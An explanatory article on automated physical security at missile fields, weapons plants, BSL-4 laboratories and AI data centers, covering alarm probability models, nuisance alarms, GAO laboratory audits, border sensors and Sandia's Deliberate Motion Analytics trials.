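# Automated physical security at nuclear sites, biolabs and AI data centers, and how it fails

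## The sites and how a guarded perimeter works

Physical security, also called physical protection, is the use of fences, locks, sensors, guards and written procedures to keep people from stealing, damaging or releasing something dangerous. Guards once did most of this by patrolling and watching, but machines now do much of it. Sensors raise alarms, software sorts them, robots and drones investigate, and at some sites a guard can fire a remotely operated gun from a control room. The method for designing these systems was developed around nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes it in the *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems*.

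The sites where a security failure could do the most harm include missile fields, nuclear weapons plants, high-containment biological laboratories and, more recently, data centers that hold the most capable AI models.

The missile field at F.E. Warren Air Force Base has about 150 Minuteman III missiles spread over 9,600 square miles of mostly empty land in three states. Staff of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, reported after a visit that each security team in the field answers alarms from ten launch facilities, which are unstaffed underground silos holding one missile each. A successful attack could damage a nuclear weapon or let the attackers take one. Security teams could also respond wrongly and kill a rancher, or lead commanders to believe that an attack on the country's nuclear forces had begun.

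Weapons plants make and refurbish warhead parts and store the uranium or plutonium that goes into them. A thief who stole enough of either could supply the material for a bomb. A saboteur could contaminate the surrounding area, and guards who misread an alarm might shoot a colleague.

Biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) laboratories, which have the highest level of containment, are for work on agents that may spread through the air and cause life-threatening disease for which no vaccine or treatment is available. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), 19 countries and Taiwan have such laboratories. The tracking project Global BioLabs (2023) found that about three quarters of those in operation are in cities. A theft or an attack could start an outbreak, as could a clumsy security response that broke containment.

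An AI data center holds model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model, and the owner cannot take it back. For this reason, Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level on the research organization RAND's AI security scale, is meant to withstand the most capable states. An attack could also wreck scarce hardware, and a mistaken security response could injure a technician or cut off a service many people rely on.

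### From alarm to response

Guarding any of these sites follows the same sequence. Detection comes first, when a sensor or a person notices that something has crossed a boundary. Next comes assessment, which means finding out what caused the alarm by camera, by robot or by sending someone to look. Meanwhile, fences, locked doors and vaults delay the intruder until the response force, the armed people who respond to alarms, can arrive and stop them.

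Sensors must detect an intruder early enough that the remaining barriers hold until the guards arrive. Suppose, with invented figures, that an intruder needs one minute to climb a fence, four to break through an outer door and eight to open a vault. The guards need ten minutes from the first alarm, including the time they spend working out what caused it. A sensor that goes off as the intruder comes over the fence gives them twelve minutes, which is enough. If the first alarm comes when the outer door gives way, they have only eight and arrive two minutes too late. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a course text from the US weapons-engineering laboratory, calls the last detection point that still leaves enough time the "critical detection point". It does not count detection after that point, and it calls a system without timely detection "ineffective".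 Slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory show how an analyst finds this point by working backwards from the intruder's escape, adding up the seconds for each step and comparing the total with the response time.

A barrier therefore gives the guards time to respond only if there is a sensor in front of it. If the first alarm is on the far side of a wall, the hour an intruder spends breaching the wall doesn't help the guards. *PPS Design* (2025), a set of workshop slides from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the US weapons plants, includes "delay after detection" among its principles. Cameras and sensors don't stop intruders, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance* (2020), written for US laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, does not accept them as barriers.

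Analysts turn the sequence into a multiplication. In the notation of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2014), for a single sensor:

P(interruption) = P(D) × P(C) × P(R|A)

P(D) is the chance that the sensor raises an alarm. P(C) is the chance that the guard interprets the alarm correctly and notifies the response force. P(R|A) is the chance that the responders, once alerted, arrive before the intruder finishes. The method is simple enough that analysts could run it on a programmable pocket calculator, and *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* supplied the code.

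Suppose a fence sensor detects 90 percent of intruders, the control room reads 90 percent of alarms correctly, and responders arrive in time in 80 percent of cases. (These numbers are also invented.) The site then interrupts 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, or about 65 percent, of intruders, even though each part succeeds at least 80 percent of the time. A second sensor deeper inside can add little, because it matters only for the 10 percent of intruders that the fence sensor missed, and its alarm comes later. If it also detects 90 percent of the intruders who reach it, but responders arrive in time in only 10 percent of those cases, it adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0081, or less than one percentage point.

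Responders must defeat the intruders as well as interrupt them. Sandia's text therefore scores each path by multiplying the chance of interruption by the chance of "neutralization", which means capturing the intruders, killing them or putting them to flight. The site's rating is that of its weakest path. Sandia's slides call the classroom shortcut for scoring a path this way "now-discredited", and practicing analysts are more likely to write out a full attack scenario and simulate it. The formula also works poorly for insiders, because an employee with a badge can bypass some of the sensors and doors, so the course handles them by hand, on worksheets. The formula is still a good guide to where a system is weak, but its results are approximate.

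### Alarms without intruders

Most alarms are not caused by intruders. A false alarm is one the equipment produces without any outside cause, while a nuisance alarm has a real but harmless cause, such as an animal, wind or a maintenance worker. Guards and police tend to call both "false", but according to Security Magazine's *Stop Nuisance Alarms!*, false alarms in this strict sense are very rare and the usual complaint is about nuisance alarms. Repairing a sensor can stop false alarms but not nuisance alarms, because a sensor that detects a passing deer is working as designed.

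Either kind lowers the middle term of the formula, the chance that an alarm is read correctly. In JAEA's model a sensor reports whatever exceeds a threshold, so an operator who lowers the threshold catches more intruders but also more noise. Suppose the site above fits a sensor that catches 99 intruders in 100. If nothing else changes, the chance of interruption rises from 65 to about 71 percent. But if the new sensor goes off so often that the control room staff grow careless and read only half its alarms correctly, the chance is 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 40 percent, which is worse than with the old sensor. The problem is acute at missile fields, because of animals and weather, but it also affects laboratories in cities. The Federal Select Agent Program warns that local police may not take a laboratory's alarm seriously because they receive so many false ones, and it encourages laboratories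 to explain to the police beforehand what a theft would mean.

### Degrees of automation

A machine can take over any step in the sequence, in whole or in part.

| Equipment | What the machine does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor with a bell | Reports that something tripped it | Finds the cause, decides, responds |
| Sensor linked to a camera | Shows the operator the place at once | Judges the picture, sends guards |
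| Classifying software | Labels the cause, and may discard the alarm | Checks the alarms that the software passes on |
| Patrol robot or drone | Goes to the alarm and sends back pictures | Steers or supervises it, judges what it finds |
| Automatic lock, barrier or tamper response | Closes a door or erases a key when a sensor trips | Resets it afterwards, or overrides it if there is time |
| Remotely operated weapon | Points and fires on command | Identifies the target, aims, pulls the trigger |
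| Autonomous weapon | Selects a target and fires | Stops it, if the design allows |

A machine has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves the action, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself but a person can stop it. Having a human on the loop protects people only if that person has time to notice a mistake and stop the machine. There may be enough time when a robot is moving toward a fence, but this is much less likely when the machine is a gun.

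These phrases apply to every row of the table, although people usually use them only for weapons. A remotely operated gun is far more dangerous than an automatic door but less automated, because a person decides each shot. When software discards an alarm, no one in the control room ever reviews it. At one of the BSL-4 laboratories that GAO visited in 2008, officials said that a system automatically sent out fire and rescue vehicles after an alarm.

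### Five laboratories, counted twice

Sites with similar things to protect have guarded them very unevenly. The clearest public evidence is GAO's *Biosafety Laboratories* (2008). Auditors visited all five BSL-4 laboratories then operating in the United States and checked each perimeter for 15 controls, including vehicle barriers, monitored cameras, armed patrols and visitor screening. GAO withheld the laboratories' names for security reasons and called them A to E. In 2009 it returned to the two with the weakest perimeter security.

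| Laboratory | Controls in 2008 (of 15) | Controls in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | No second visit |
| B | 15 | No second visit |
| C | 3 | 8, plus 2 in part, counting upgrades due that fall |
| D | 13 | No second visit |
| E | 4 | 6 |

Laboratories C and E were missing the first steps of the sequence. Neither had a command center, live-monitored cameras, or an intrusion alarm connected to cameras. At C, the auditors saw a pedestrian walk into the building through an unguarded loading dock. E paid an outside company to monitor its alarm remotely, but the company had nobody on site and could not tell what had set the alarm off, so E had some detection but very little assessment.

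Laboratories C and E had nonetheless met the requirements of their regulator, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC required a security plan based on each site's own risk assessment but prescribed no particular perimeter controls. A, B and D did better because other federal bodies that owned or oversaw them demanded more. Security officials at C and E told GAO that their managers had little incentive to spend money on security, since the laboratories already complied.

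The CDC's parent department replied that the laboratories differed because their risks differed, and it fairly asked what research supported the 15 controls. GAO had drawn the list from its own experience and from commonly accepted principles. It looked only at perimeters and did not test whether any control worked, so a count of 14 shows that the equipment was there but not that it would have caught anyone. Still, the gap between 15 and 3 is too wide for disagreements over the list to explain.

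By the time of GAO's *Biosafety Laboratories* (2009), Lab C had gates at the loading dock, a command center and a guard at the main entrance around the clock. The guard was unarmed because officials considered armed guards "cost prohibitive". Lab E had added vehicle barriers and frosted a window that let people on nearby roofs see into the laboratory. Lab E's head of research operations disputed the original findings, saying that the windows were bulletproof, barred and alarmed. GAO stood by its count and found that the CDC had taken only limited action.

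In October 2011, the CDC and the Department of Agriculture proposed minimum standards for the most dangerous agents, and GAO then marked its recommendation as implemented. The current regulation, published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), covers "Tier 1" agents, which include Ebola virus. Laboratories that hold them need at least three barriers that each add delay, an intrusion detection system wherever nobody is present, and staff who can interpret an alarm, which addresses the weakness GAO found at E. They must also either establish that guards or police will arrive within 15 minutes or have barriers that hold until responders arrive.

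That "or" is a weakness, because a laboratory that meets the 15-minute limit, which runs from the alarm to the responders' arrival at the first barrier, does not, on the face of the text, have to show that its barriers would hold for as long. The program's guidance suggests comparing the response time with the barriers' delay time, as the principle of timely detection requires. It takes the 15-minute target from Defense Department standards for high-consequence assets. Some of GAO's 15 controls also remain optional for most laboratories. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, only laboratories with the viruses of smallpox, foot-and-mouth disease or rinderpest must have surveillance cameras. For smallpox virus, the regulation also requires a trained security force on site at all times, a continuously staffed operations center and a fourth barrier.

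### Why operators automate, and what stays hidden

The most obvious reason to automate is money. The select agent program tells laboratories that spending money on a sensor may help them more than spending it on another lock. Idaho National Laboratory's *Advanced Security Technologies* presents remotely operated weapons as part of a cost-effective response force for nuclear power plants. It includes a plan to help install them at one or more sites. Distance matters as much at a missile field, where posting a guard at every silo would require a far larger force.

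Legoux (2019), in *Brief Review of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Systems for Security*, told a nuclear security audience that patrol robots prevent fatigue and boredom and keep guards out of harm's way, and that one operator with remote weapons can respond almost instantly at several points. Legoux also noted that automated access control can lengthen the response, because no guard is standing at the door, and that remote weapons, which came from the military, do not always meet the safety requirements of a civilian site. Legoux asked whether surveillance robots were needed at all, and listed "marketing tool" among their benefits. A site operator who uses automation to cut staff may therefore raise the first term of the formula and lower the last.

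Outsiders can rarely check which way the balance falls at a given site. The method is public, but the numbers that go into it are not. According to Sandia's text, results are accurate only with detection and delay values measured at the site itself. Laboratories have good reason to keep their security plans confidential, and the select agent program urges them not to publish where they keep agents or in what quantity. In 2009, a federal working group on laboratory security refused to give even GAO its minutes. No complete list of the world's high-containment laboratories exists, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026). GAO could inspect privately run laboratories because they came under a federal program, but no comparable public count seems to exist for the data centers that hold model weights. Public information tends to come from audits and from incidents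 too serious to keep quiet, so it is better evidence of how these systems fail than of how often they work.

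## Sensors and the alarms that animals and weather set off

An outdoor sensor measures something that a person would change, such as the tension in a wire or the strength of a radio signal, so anything else that causes the same change also sets it off.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and nuclear fuel plants in the United States, explains the common types of perimeter sensor in Regulatory Guide 5.44, *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997). In a microwave sensor, a transmitter sends a beam to a receiver, which compares the energy arriving with the level it recorded when the path was clear. A person in the beam raises or lowers that energy. Some units hold the transmitter and receiver in one housing and, like a small radar, use the reflected signal to measure how far away a moving object is.

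One type of buried sensor uses two cables, one that leaks radio energy and one that picks it up. A body crossing above them disturbs the field between them. Active infrared sensors send narrow beams to a receiver and raise an alarm when something interrupts one. Passive infrared sensors emit nothing and respond to changes in the infrared pattern in front of them. Fence sensors may respond to shaking, to a bent or cut wire, or to pressure on an optical fiber, which changes the pattern of light leaving the far end.

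Each type has its own harmless triggers.

| Sensor | What it measures | What sets it off harmlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Fence vibration | Shaking or strain in the fence | Wind, hail, trash blowing against the fence |
| Microwave beam | Energy reaching the receiver | Tumbleweed, paper, moving bushes, people or vehicles passing nearby |
| Buried cable pair | Radio field above the cables | Moving plants, rippling water, traffic |
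| Infrared beams | Whether the beam arrives | Fog, rain, snow, sunshine on the receiver, frost shifting the posts |

No sensor therefore suits every site. The NRC tells operators to consider soil, drainage, lightning, nearby roads and the kinds and numbers of local wildlife before choosing a sensor, and to keep the ground around it clear of plants. Some nuisance alarms will remain even with these precautions.

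### Where to set the threshold

Electronics can filter out some of the noise. Some fence sensors, for example, ignore vibrations too fast for a moving person to have caused. But a small person crawling slowly and a large rabbit running can produce similar readings, and the operator has to decide how strong a reading must be to trigger an alarm.

Suppose a sensor scores each disturbance. In this invented example, people score 10 on average and rabbits 5, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

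| Alarm threshold | People detected | Alarms per 1,000 rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84% | 67 |
| 7 | 93% | 159 |
| 6 | 98% | 309 |

Lowering the threshold from 8 to 6 cuts the share of people who go undetected from 16 percent to 2 percent, but it more than quadruples the number of rabbit alarms. No setting detects every person and filters out every rabbit, because the curves for people and rabbits overlap. Larger animals are even harder to filter out. A deer can weigh more than a small adult, so a threshold high enough to exclude the deer would also miss the adult.

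Adding a second sensor of a different type still leaves a trade-off between detection and nuisance alarms. If two sensors each detect 90 percent of intruders and their misses are unrelated, at least one will detect 99 percent, but guards who respond to either sensor also get the nuisance alarms from both. If the system only raises an alarm when both go off, most of the nuisance alarms disappear, but detection falls to 81 percent. The NRC recommends combining different types of sensors where one alone does not detect well enough.

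### What US guidance allows

Detection probability, the P(D) in JAEA's formula, applies only to a stated kind of intrusion. The nuisance alarm rate is the number of nuisance alarms one zone produces in a given time. A zone is a stretch of perimeter with its own alarm. It is usually no more than 100 meters long, so that a person standing at one end can see all of it.

The NRC's design goal is a 90 percent probability of detecting anyone who weighs at least 35 kilograms (77 pounds), whether that person is walking, running, jumping, crawling or rolling. The operator should have 95 percent confidence in that figure. Each zone should produce no more than one false alarm and one nuisance alarm a day.

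To check detection, a tester crosses each zone 30 times, and the sensor passes if it detects every crossing. A sensor that detects only 90 percent of crossings would pass about 4 percent of the time (0.9 to the 30th power), so a pass is good evidence that the true rate is higher. If the sensor misses once and technicians find nothing wrong with it, the NRC also accepts 39 detections out of 40, and its table of passing scores extends to 48 out of 50. These scores are weaker evidence because a 90 percent sensor would reach the first about 8 percent of the time and the second about 11 percent, which leaves the confidence that the true rate is above 90 percent at less than 95 percent.

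The alarm limits allow many alarms across a whole site. A two-kilometer perimeter has 20 zones of 100 meters, so a site that size could have 20 false alarms and 20 nuisance alarms a day, an average of one every 36 minutes, and still meet the goal. The NRC also recommends that operators collect data for a year after installing a system and then set rates that fit the site.

The NRC defines a false alarm as one "without an apparent cause", so its distinction between the two kinds of alarm depends partly on whether anyone finds the cause. If a rabbit sets off a sensor and runs off before the camera shows it, the alarm can be recorded as an equipment fault. Good assessment therefore affects the alarm statistics as well as the response.

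Revision 3, from 1997, was still the latest issued version in September 2026, according to the NRC's list of guides, *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*. NRC staff decided in June 2020 to revise it. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* calls it "technically out of date" and notes that newer technologies need different tests. The NRC's 2023 draft replacement, *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems*, keeps the 35-kilogram intruder and the same limits on alarms. Licensees may use other methods if they satisfy the underlying regulations. The guide does not cover missile silos, which belong to the Air Force.

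### Camels, raccoons and a cat

At missile silos, sensitive detection equipment stands alone in open country. A State Historical Society of North Dakota marker, reproduced in the Historical Marker Database's *Launch Facility Security*, describes the system at a silo that held a missile until 1997. An outer zone detected motion above ground, and an inner zone detected intrusion into the underground part. An outer-zone alarm went to an officer in a launch control center about 20 miles away. The officer called a security controller, who had two armed guards drive to the silo.

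The Air Force made the sensors unusually sensitive as a precaution against sabotage, according to the National Park Service, and squirrels, rabbits and even grasshoppers often set them off. LIFE magazine reported in 1964 that an armed team in South Dakota had hurried to a silo and found two camels, escaped from a nearby Passion Play, rubbing against the fence. A local resident who had noticed that guards responded to grazing cows once threw a raccoon over the fence as a prank.

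With a camera, guards could have settled each of these cases in seconds, but the silos had none. *Remote video assessment for missile launch facilities* (1995), a Sandia abstract, reported that guards had to go to the site to assess every alarm. Sandia's engineers were looking for a cheap way to send pictures back, preferably over the existing copper cable, which ran up to 30 miles.

Almost three decades later, the copper was still in use at F.E. Warren. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Will Guard its New Sentinel ICBMs, Part 3*, Lt. Col. Eric Green, who worked on the replacement missile, said guards had to inspect virtually every alarm in person, "even if it's a rabbit or a tumbleweed going through". The Air Force planned to replace the copper with optical fiber, which would let guards view the site remotely and decide when no response was needed. In March 2025, guards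 were still driving out to secure the silo and reset the alarm, according to Cole's *Missile Security*. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missile wings, also has guards check the vegetation around silos to prevent such alarms.

*Inside An F.E. Warren Air Force Base Secret Underground Missile Bunker* (Jean, 2025) quotes guards interviewed that August at one of the base's alert facilities, the staffed buildings from which teams go out to the silos. Senior Airman Aaliyah James said a week of day or night shifts would probably bring "at least 10 to 15" alerts. Most came from a gray-brown cat that liked to sleep on one side of the facility. Lt. Nolan Murgatroyd had counted more than 300 alerts in five years without seeing a human threat. The guards put on armor and take their weapons every time because they know that constant harmless alarms breed complacency, which contributed to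 the 2012 break-in at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee.

### A real intruder at Minot

Some alarms come from real intruders. On April 15, 2010, a protester climbed the fence of a Minot Air Force Base Minuteman III silo near Parshall, North Dakota, and placed several objects on the surface of the site. According to *Team Minot responds to incident at launch facility* (Arellano, 2010), the alarm came at about 9:00 a.m. Security forces saw the man talking on a cell phone, and an alarm response team detained him at about 9:15. He did not reach any underground part of the site. A bomb disposal team then inspected his car, and federal agents opened an investigation.

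Every step worked, from the sensor to the arrest. However, Arellano wrote for the base's public affairs office, and a man standing on a silo making a phone call is much easier to detect and arrest than one who has come to break in. The episode also doesn't show how likely the sensors are to detect an intruder. Missed intruders leave no alarms to count, so the public record contains far more information about nuisance alarms than about missed intrusions. The National Park Service found no potentially dangerous breach of a Minuteman silo in Air Force records, which suggests that serious attempts are very rare or nonexistent.

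### How likely is it that an alarm is real?

The guards' figures allow a rough estimate for the whole field. If each of F.E. Warren's 15 alert facilities gets 12 alerts a week on the day shift and 12 on the night shift, the field gets 12 × 2 × 15 × 52 = 18,720 a year, or about 51 a day. Suppose that one real intrusion happens each year, probably an overestimate, and that the sensors detect an intruder with a probability of 0.9, the NRC's goal for civilian sites.

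Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the number of alarms:

P(intruder | alarm) = P(alarm | intruder) × P(intruder) ÷ P(alarm)

The left side is the chance that a given alarm is real. P(alarm | intruder) is the detection probability. P(intruder) is the chance that an intrusion begins in any particular minute, and P(alarm) is the chance that an alarm of any kind does. Each of these last two is a yearly count divided by the number of minutes in a year, so the minutes cancel:

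0.9 × 1 ÷ 18,721 ≈ 0.00005

About one alarm in 20,800 is real, so a guard who assumed every alarm was harmless would be right 99.995 percent of the time but would miss the real one.

The weakest input is the number of alarms, which comes from a single facility where a cat caused most of them, so it may be too high for other facilities. If the true total is a tenth as large, about one alarm in 2,100 is real. The number of sites will also change. The Air Force has begun dismantling parts of the Minuteman III system to make way for its successor, according to *New Sentinel missile system will bring major changes to F.E. Warren* (Tolman, 2026). *Contamination prompts Wyoming air base to halt Minuteman III communications testers* (Stassis, 2026) still listed 150 missiles at the base that August.

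Murgatroyd's experience fits the estimate but cannot confirm it. Even if one alert in 100 were real, a guard who answered 300 alerts would have about a 5 percent chance of never meeting an intruder. One guard's record therefore cannot show whether real alerts are rare or extremely rare.

Better sensors alone would do little to raise the tiny chance that an alarm is real, because intrusions are so rare. Spread over 150 silos, 18,720 alarms a year come to about one per silo every three days, already well below the NRC's limit for civilian sites of one nuisance alarm per zone per day.

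### What a filter would do

Suppose the Air Force adds software that discards 99 percent of the harmless alarms but also 5 percent of the real ones. About 187 harmless alarms a year remain, or roughly one every two days across the whole field. The chance that a remaining alarm is real rises almost a hundredfold but is still less than half a percent.

| Assumptions | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance after the filter |
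|---|---|---|
| One intrusion a year, 18,720 harmless alarms | 1 in 20,800 | 1 in 220 |
| One intrusion in ten years, 18,720 harmless alarms | 1 in 208,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
| One intrusion a year, 1,872 harmless alarms | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 23 |

If a site has one intrusion and 18,720 harmless alarms a year, the filter would have to remove about 99.995 percent of the harmless alarms and keep every real one for a remaining alarm to have an even chance of being real.

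The filter also lowers the chance of detecting an intruder, from 90 percent to 85.5 percent (0.9 × 0.95). At one intrusion a year, it would discard a real alarm about once every 22 years. That assumes intruders do not adapt to the software, but a capable attacker would try to.

Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much it helps guards assess alarms. In JAEA's formula, it lowers the chance of detection by 5 percent, so the chance that guards read an alarm correctly has to rise by slightly more than 5 percent to make up for the loss. If guards facing 51 alarms a day read 80 percent of them correctly, they would need to read about 84 percent correctly with the filter. Guards who assess alarms from a desk in a control room might well improve that much. The case is weaker at a missile field where guards already drive to every alarm, because the filter would mainly save them trips,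 and nobody would go to a silo whose alarm it had discarded.

### The border, where intrusions are common

Sensors along US borders offer a useful comparison because real crossings happen there every day. In 2005 the Border Patrol had more than 11,000 sensors along the Mexican and Canadian borders, most of them buried devices that respond to ground vibration or metal. *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005), by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General, covers five 24-hour periods in April and May of that year in three sectors on each border.

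| | Southwest border | Northern border |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor alerts | 29,710 | 2,077 |
| Average time between alerts in each sector | 44 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Arrests following an alert | 252 | 5 |
| Alerts per arrest | 118 | 415 |
| Alerts whose cause nobody determined | 62% | 7% |

Of the southwest alerts that agents could explain, 92 percent were harmless. Nearly all of those came from local traffic, trains, animals or similar sources, and an agent had to go out to identify the cause. Broken sensors, repair work and weather accounted for only 2 percent of explained alerts, which suggests that equipment faults are a small part of the problem. Agents could adjust the sensors' sensitivity, but no setting could separate legal from illegal activity, because a rancher and a smuggler shake the ground the same way.

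The other 8 percent of explained alerts involved people crossing illegally or apparently about to. That share is far higher than at a missile field, which makes the same imaginary filter far more useful. Of about 11,300 explained alerts, roughly 900 were real and 10,400 harmless. The filter would leave about 860 real alarms and 100 harmless ones, so almost nine in ten would be real, but it would also have discarded about 45 real alarms in five days. At the silos, more than 99 percent of the alarms left by the same filter would be harmless. A vendor's accuracy figures are therefore of little use to a buyer who does not know how often intrusions occur at the site.

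These figures are rougher than they look in the table, because the unexplained alerts may have had a different mix of causes from the explained ones. The sectors also kept records inconsistently. One labeled 10,252 alerts "Unidentified" and only three "Not Available", while another labeled 7,503 "Not Available" and none "Unidentified". Counting arrests understates the number of real alarms, because some people turned back or escaped.

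On the southwest border, 57 percent of the Border Patrol's camera observations ended in an arrest, a much higher rate than for sensor alerts. The inspector general warned against comparing the two directly. Staff created a camera record only after they had seen something suspicious, whereas every sensor alert created one automatically.

Many alerts on the southwest border went unexplained because a dispatcher could not pass them on in time, no agent was free, or the agent arrived too late. The missile wing avoids this by sending a team to nearly every alarm, which the Border Patrol could not do with an alert every 44 seconds. The Border Patrol's cameras might have helped, but a sensor alert did not automatically turn the nearest camera toward the site, even after more than $429 million of federal spending since 1997. An assistant in the communications center had to choose a camera and steer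 it by hand. At one location, a single assistant was handling the radio, the sensor alerts and 32 cameras.

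## Software and robots that check what caused an alarm

Software can do much of the work that the Border Patrol's assistants did by hand. It combines signals from several sensors, links those that seem to come from one moving object and classifies the object. Then it either discards the alarm or passes it to a guard, usually with a picture.

*A Review of Physical Security Robotics at Sandia National Laboratories* (Roehrig, 1990) describes a portable station with a radar, an infrared sensor, microphones and a camera. A program combined the station's alarms with weather readings and the operator's judgments of earlier alarms. The program alerted the operator only when the result passed a limit the operator had chosen.

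### Recognizing deliberate motion

Sandia developed its current filter, Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), with Management Sciences, a small company in Albuquerque. Part of the money came from the Energy Department's Light Water Reactor Sustainability (LWRS) program, which Idaho National Laboratory coordinates. The program aims to reduce the cost of security at nuclear plants, and radar alone is a poor way to do that. *LWRS Newsletter* (2022) shows a radar screen with about 100 nuisance alarms from ten minutes of light rain. DMA looks for steady movement toward the site, which rain and grass rarely produce.

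*A Novel Architecture for Intrusion Detection Based On "Deliberate Motion Analytics"* (Russell, Stern and Blemel, 2022) describes the method. The software matches detections from different sensors by place and time and links them into tracks. A Kalman filter, a standard formula for following moving objects, uses a track's position and speed to predict where the next detection should appear, then corrects the track when the detection arrives. One detection may fit several tracks or none, so DMA keeps several explanations open, a technique called multi-hypothesis tracking. It updates the probability of each explanation with every new detection. If more evidence is likely to arrive soon, the software delays its decision.

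Waiting for more detections helps because even a short track can overcome a very low base rate. To take invented numbers, suppose the odds that a new track is a person rather than blowing grass start at 1 to 100,000, and each further detection on a line toward the fence is four times as likely if the track is a person. Eight such detections multiply the odds by about 65,500, which still leaves grass more likely. A ninth raises the multiple to about 262,000, making a person more likely by 2.6 to 1. Real evidence builds up more slowly because one gust moves a whole field of grass, so the detections are not independent.

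Animals are harder to rule out, because a deer can also walk in a straight line. If each detection is only 1.1 times as likely for a person as for a deer, and the starting odds are the same as before, it takes 121 detections to reach even odds. By then an intruder may be through the fence. DMA should therefore do much better against weather than against wildlife, and its trials suggest it does.

DMA also changes whether it needs alarms from two sensors or only one, depending on conditions. Russell (2025), in *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm*, gives the example of a camera pointed at the sun, which will miss an intruder that a radar can still detect. In a windy field, where video software raises repeated alarms, it makes more sense to wait until the radar also detects something.

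When DMA classifies a track as a threat, it sends an alarm through an ordinary switch, so it works with existing control room equipment. A camera turns to the spot and shows the guard what is there, which the Border Patrol's cameras did not do automatically. The guard still judges every alarm DMA sends, but not the tracks it discards.

Delaying a decision about an alarm leaves less time to respond. Sandia's proposed layout for a small reactor has a cleared strip 40 meters wide. A person walking at one foot per second, the slow pace Sandia uses in its tests, takes 131 seconds to cross it, while a runner at ten feet per second takes 13. Sandia hopes to gain time by detecting people beyond the fence, where ordinary sensors would produce too many nuisance alarms to be useful.

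### What the trials found

Sandia has tried DMA on its own test grounds and at working nuclear plants. The counts below come from Russell's *Performance of DMA Fused Radar and Video* (2021), *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)* (2023) and *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (2023).

| Trial | Duration | Nuisance alarms from the sensors | Nuisance alarms from DMA |
|---|---|---|---|
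| Between two fences, 2015 | 6 months | More than 150,000 | 1 |
| Desert, beyond the fence | 28 hours | 158,599 | 0 |
| First plant pilot, 2022 | 61 hours | Thousands | None from weather, too many from wildlife |
| Second plant pilot, 2022 | 15 days | Thousands from rain, hundreds from birds | Fewer than 1 a day, all from birds |
| Test bed, one zone | 23.9 days | Not given | 20, all from wildlife |
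| Test bed, all four sides | About 60 days | About 10 million | 0, estimated from part of the data |

The drop from ten million alarms to none is less impressive than it looks, because the ten million are individual radar detections, far more than any control room would try to answer, and the zero is an estimate based on about 1.6 million of them. The NRC's limit of one nuisance alarm per zone per day is a fairer comparison. The single-zone test bed met that limit, with 0.84 a day. At that rate, a 20-zone perimeter would still give guards about 17 wildlife alarms a day.

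The desert result is even weaker evidence. If alarms arrive at random, a system that averages 2.6 a day has a 5 percent chance of producing none in 28 hours, so the true rate could still be well above the NRC's limit. Russell called it "premature" to state a nuisance alarm rate and suspected that a bad camera or an unstable tower had inflated the video count. The six-month trial is much better evidence, although the two fences probably kept most animals out.

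To test detection, testers made 35 crossings in each of four ways: walking, running, crawling on hands and knees, and crawling on their bellies. The system detected all 140. For each kind of crossing, that gives 95 percent confidence that the true detection rate is at least 92 percent. Russell (2026) reports in *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* that the results of more than 576 further tests, on a site built to resemble a small reactor, exceeded the Energy Department's perimeter requirements. The first plant pilot met those detection requirements for all but one kind of simulated intruder.

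Russell estimates that, for a site with sides 400 meters long, a DMA perimeter would cost 40 percent less than a traditional one. It would need 1,920 meters of fence instead of 3,280, and no light poles instead of 48. In *Advanced Sensor Fusion Using Low-Cost Sensors for Dramatic Physical Security Cost Reduction* (2024), Blemel, who works for Management Sciences, expects sites to need fewer responders and suggests that one remote force could serve several reactors. A site that cut its responders in this way would depend more on the filter, because it would have fewer people nearby to make up for a late or missed alarm.

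US rules do not yet fit such a design. *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026) finds that a commercial plant could use DMA but would need an exemption to remove the cleared zone that the NRC requires on both sides of the perimeter barrier. DMA also covers the whole perimeter at once, whereas the NRC's guide divides it into zones of up to 100 meters. Horowitz thinks this difference is very likely to affect whether the NRC accepts the system. Under the NRC's draft guide, both the plant and a qualified independent body, such as a national laboratory, would test any new type of sensor system. Sandia is a national laboratory, but it helped to develop DMA, so another body should do the independent test.

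After a briefing in July 2024, the NRC asked Sandia to look for ways an intruder might cross a DMA zone undetected. Sandia planned to invite NRC specialists and other agencies to take part, and expected to finish by June 2026. It also expected to restrict the report and probably to classify any weaknesses it found. There are good reasons for that secrecy, but it leaves the public with only the favorable trials. The commercial version of DMA is due in September 2028.

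Commercial vendors may also count alarms differently. T&D World's *Intrusion Detection System Uses Radar and Sensing* describes a trial in which fusion software from the radar maker SpotterRF let through 973 "true" alarms, fewer than 20 a day. An alarm counted as true if a vehicle, person or animal had caused it. Alarms caused by animals are usually classed as nuisance alarms, so a buyer cannot tell from the figure how many callouts would be wasted.

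### Neural networks and language models

DMA combines rules about motion with some machine learning. Other filters rely mainly on neural networks, which learn from labeled examples what a climber or a rainstorm looks like. This is difficult because the same event produces different signals at different sites.

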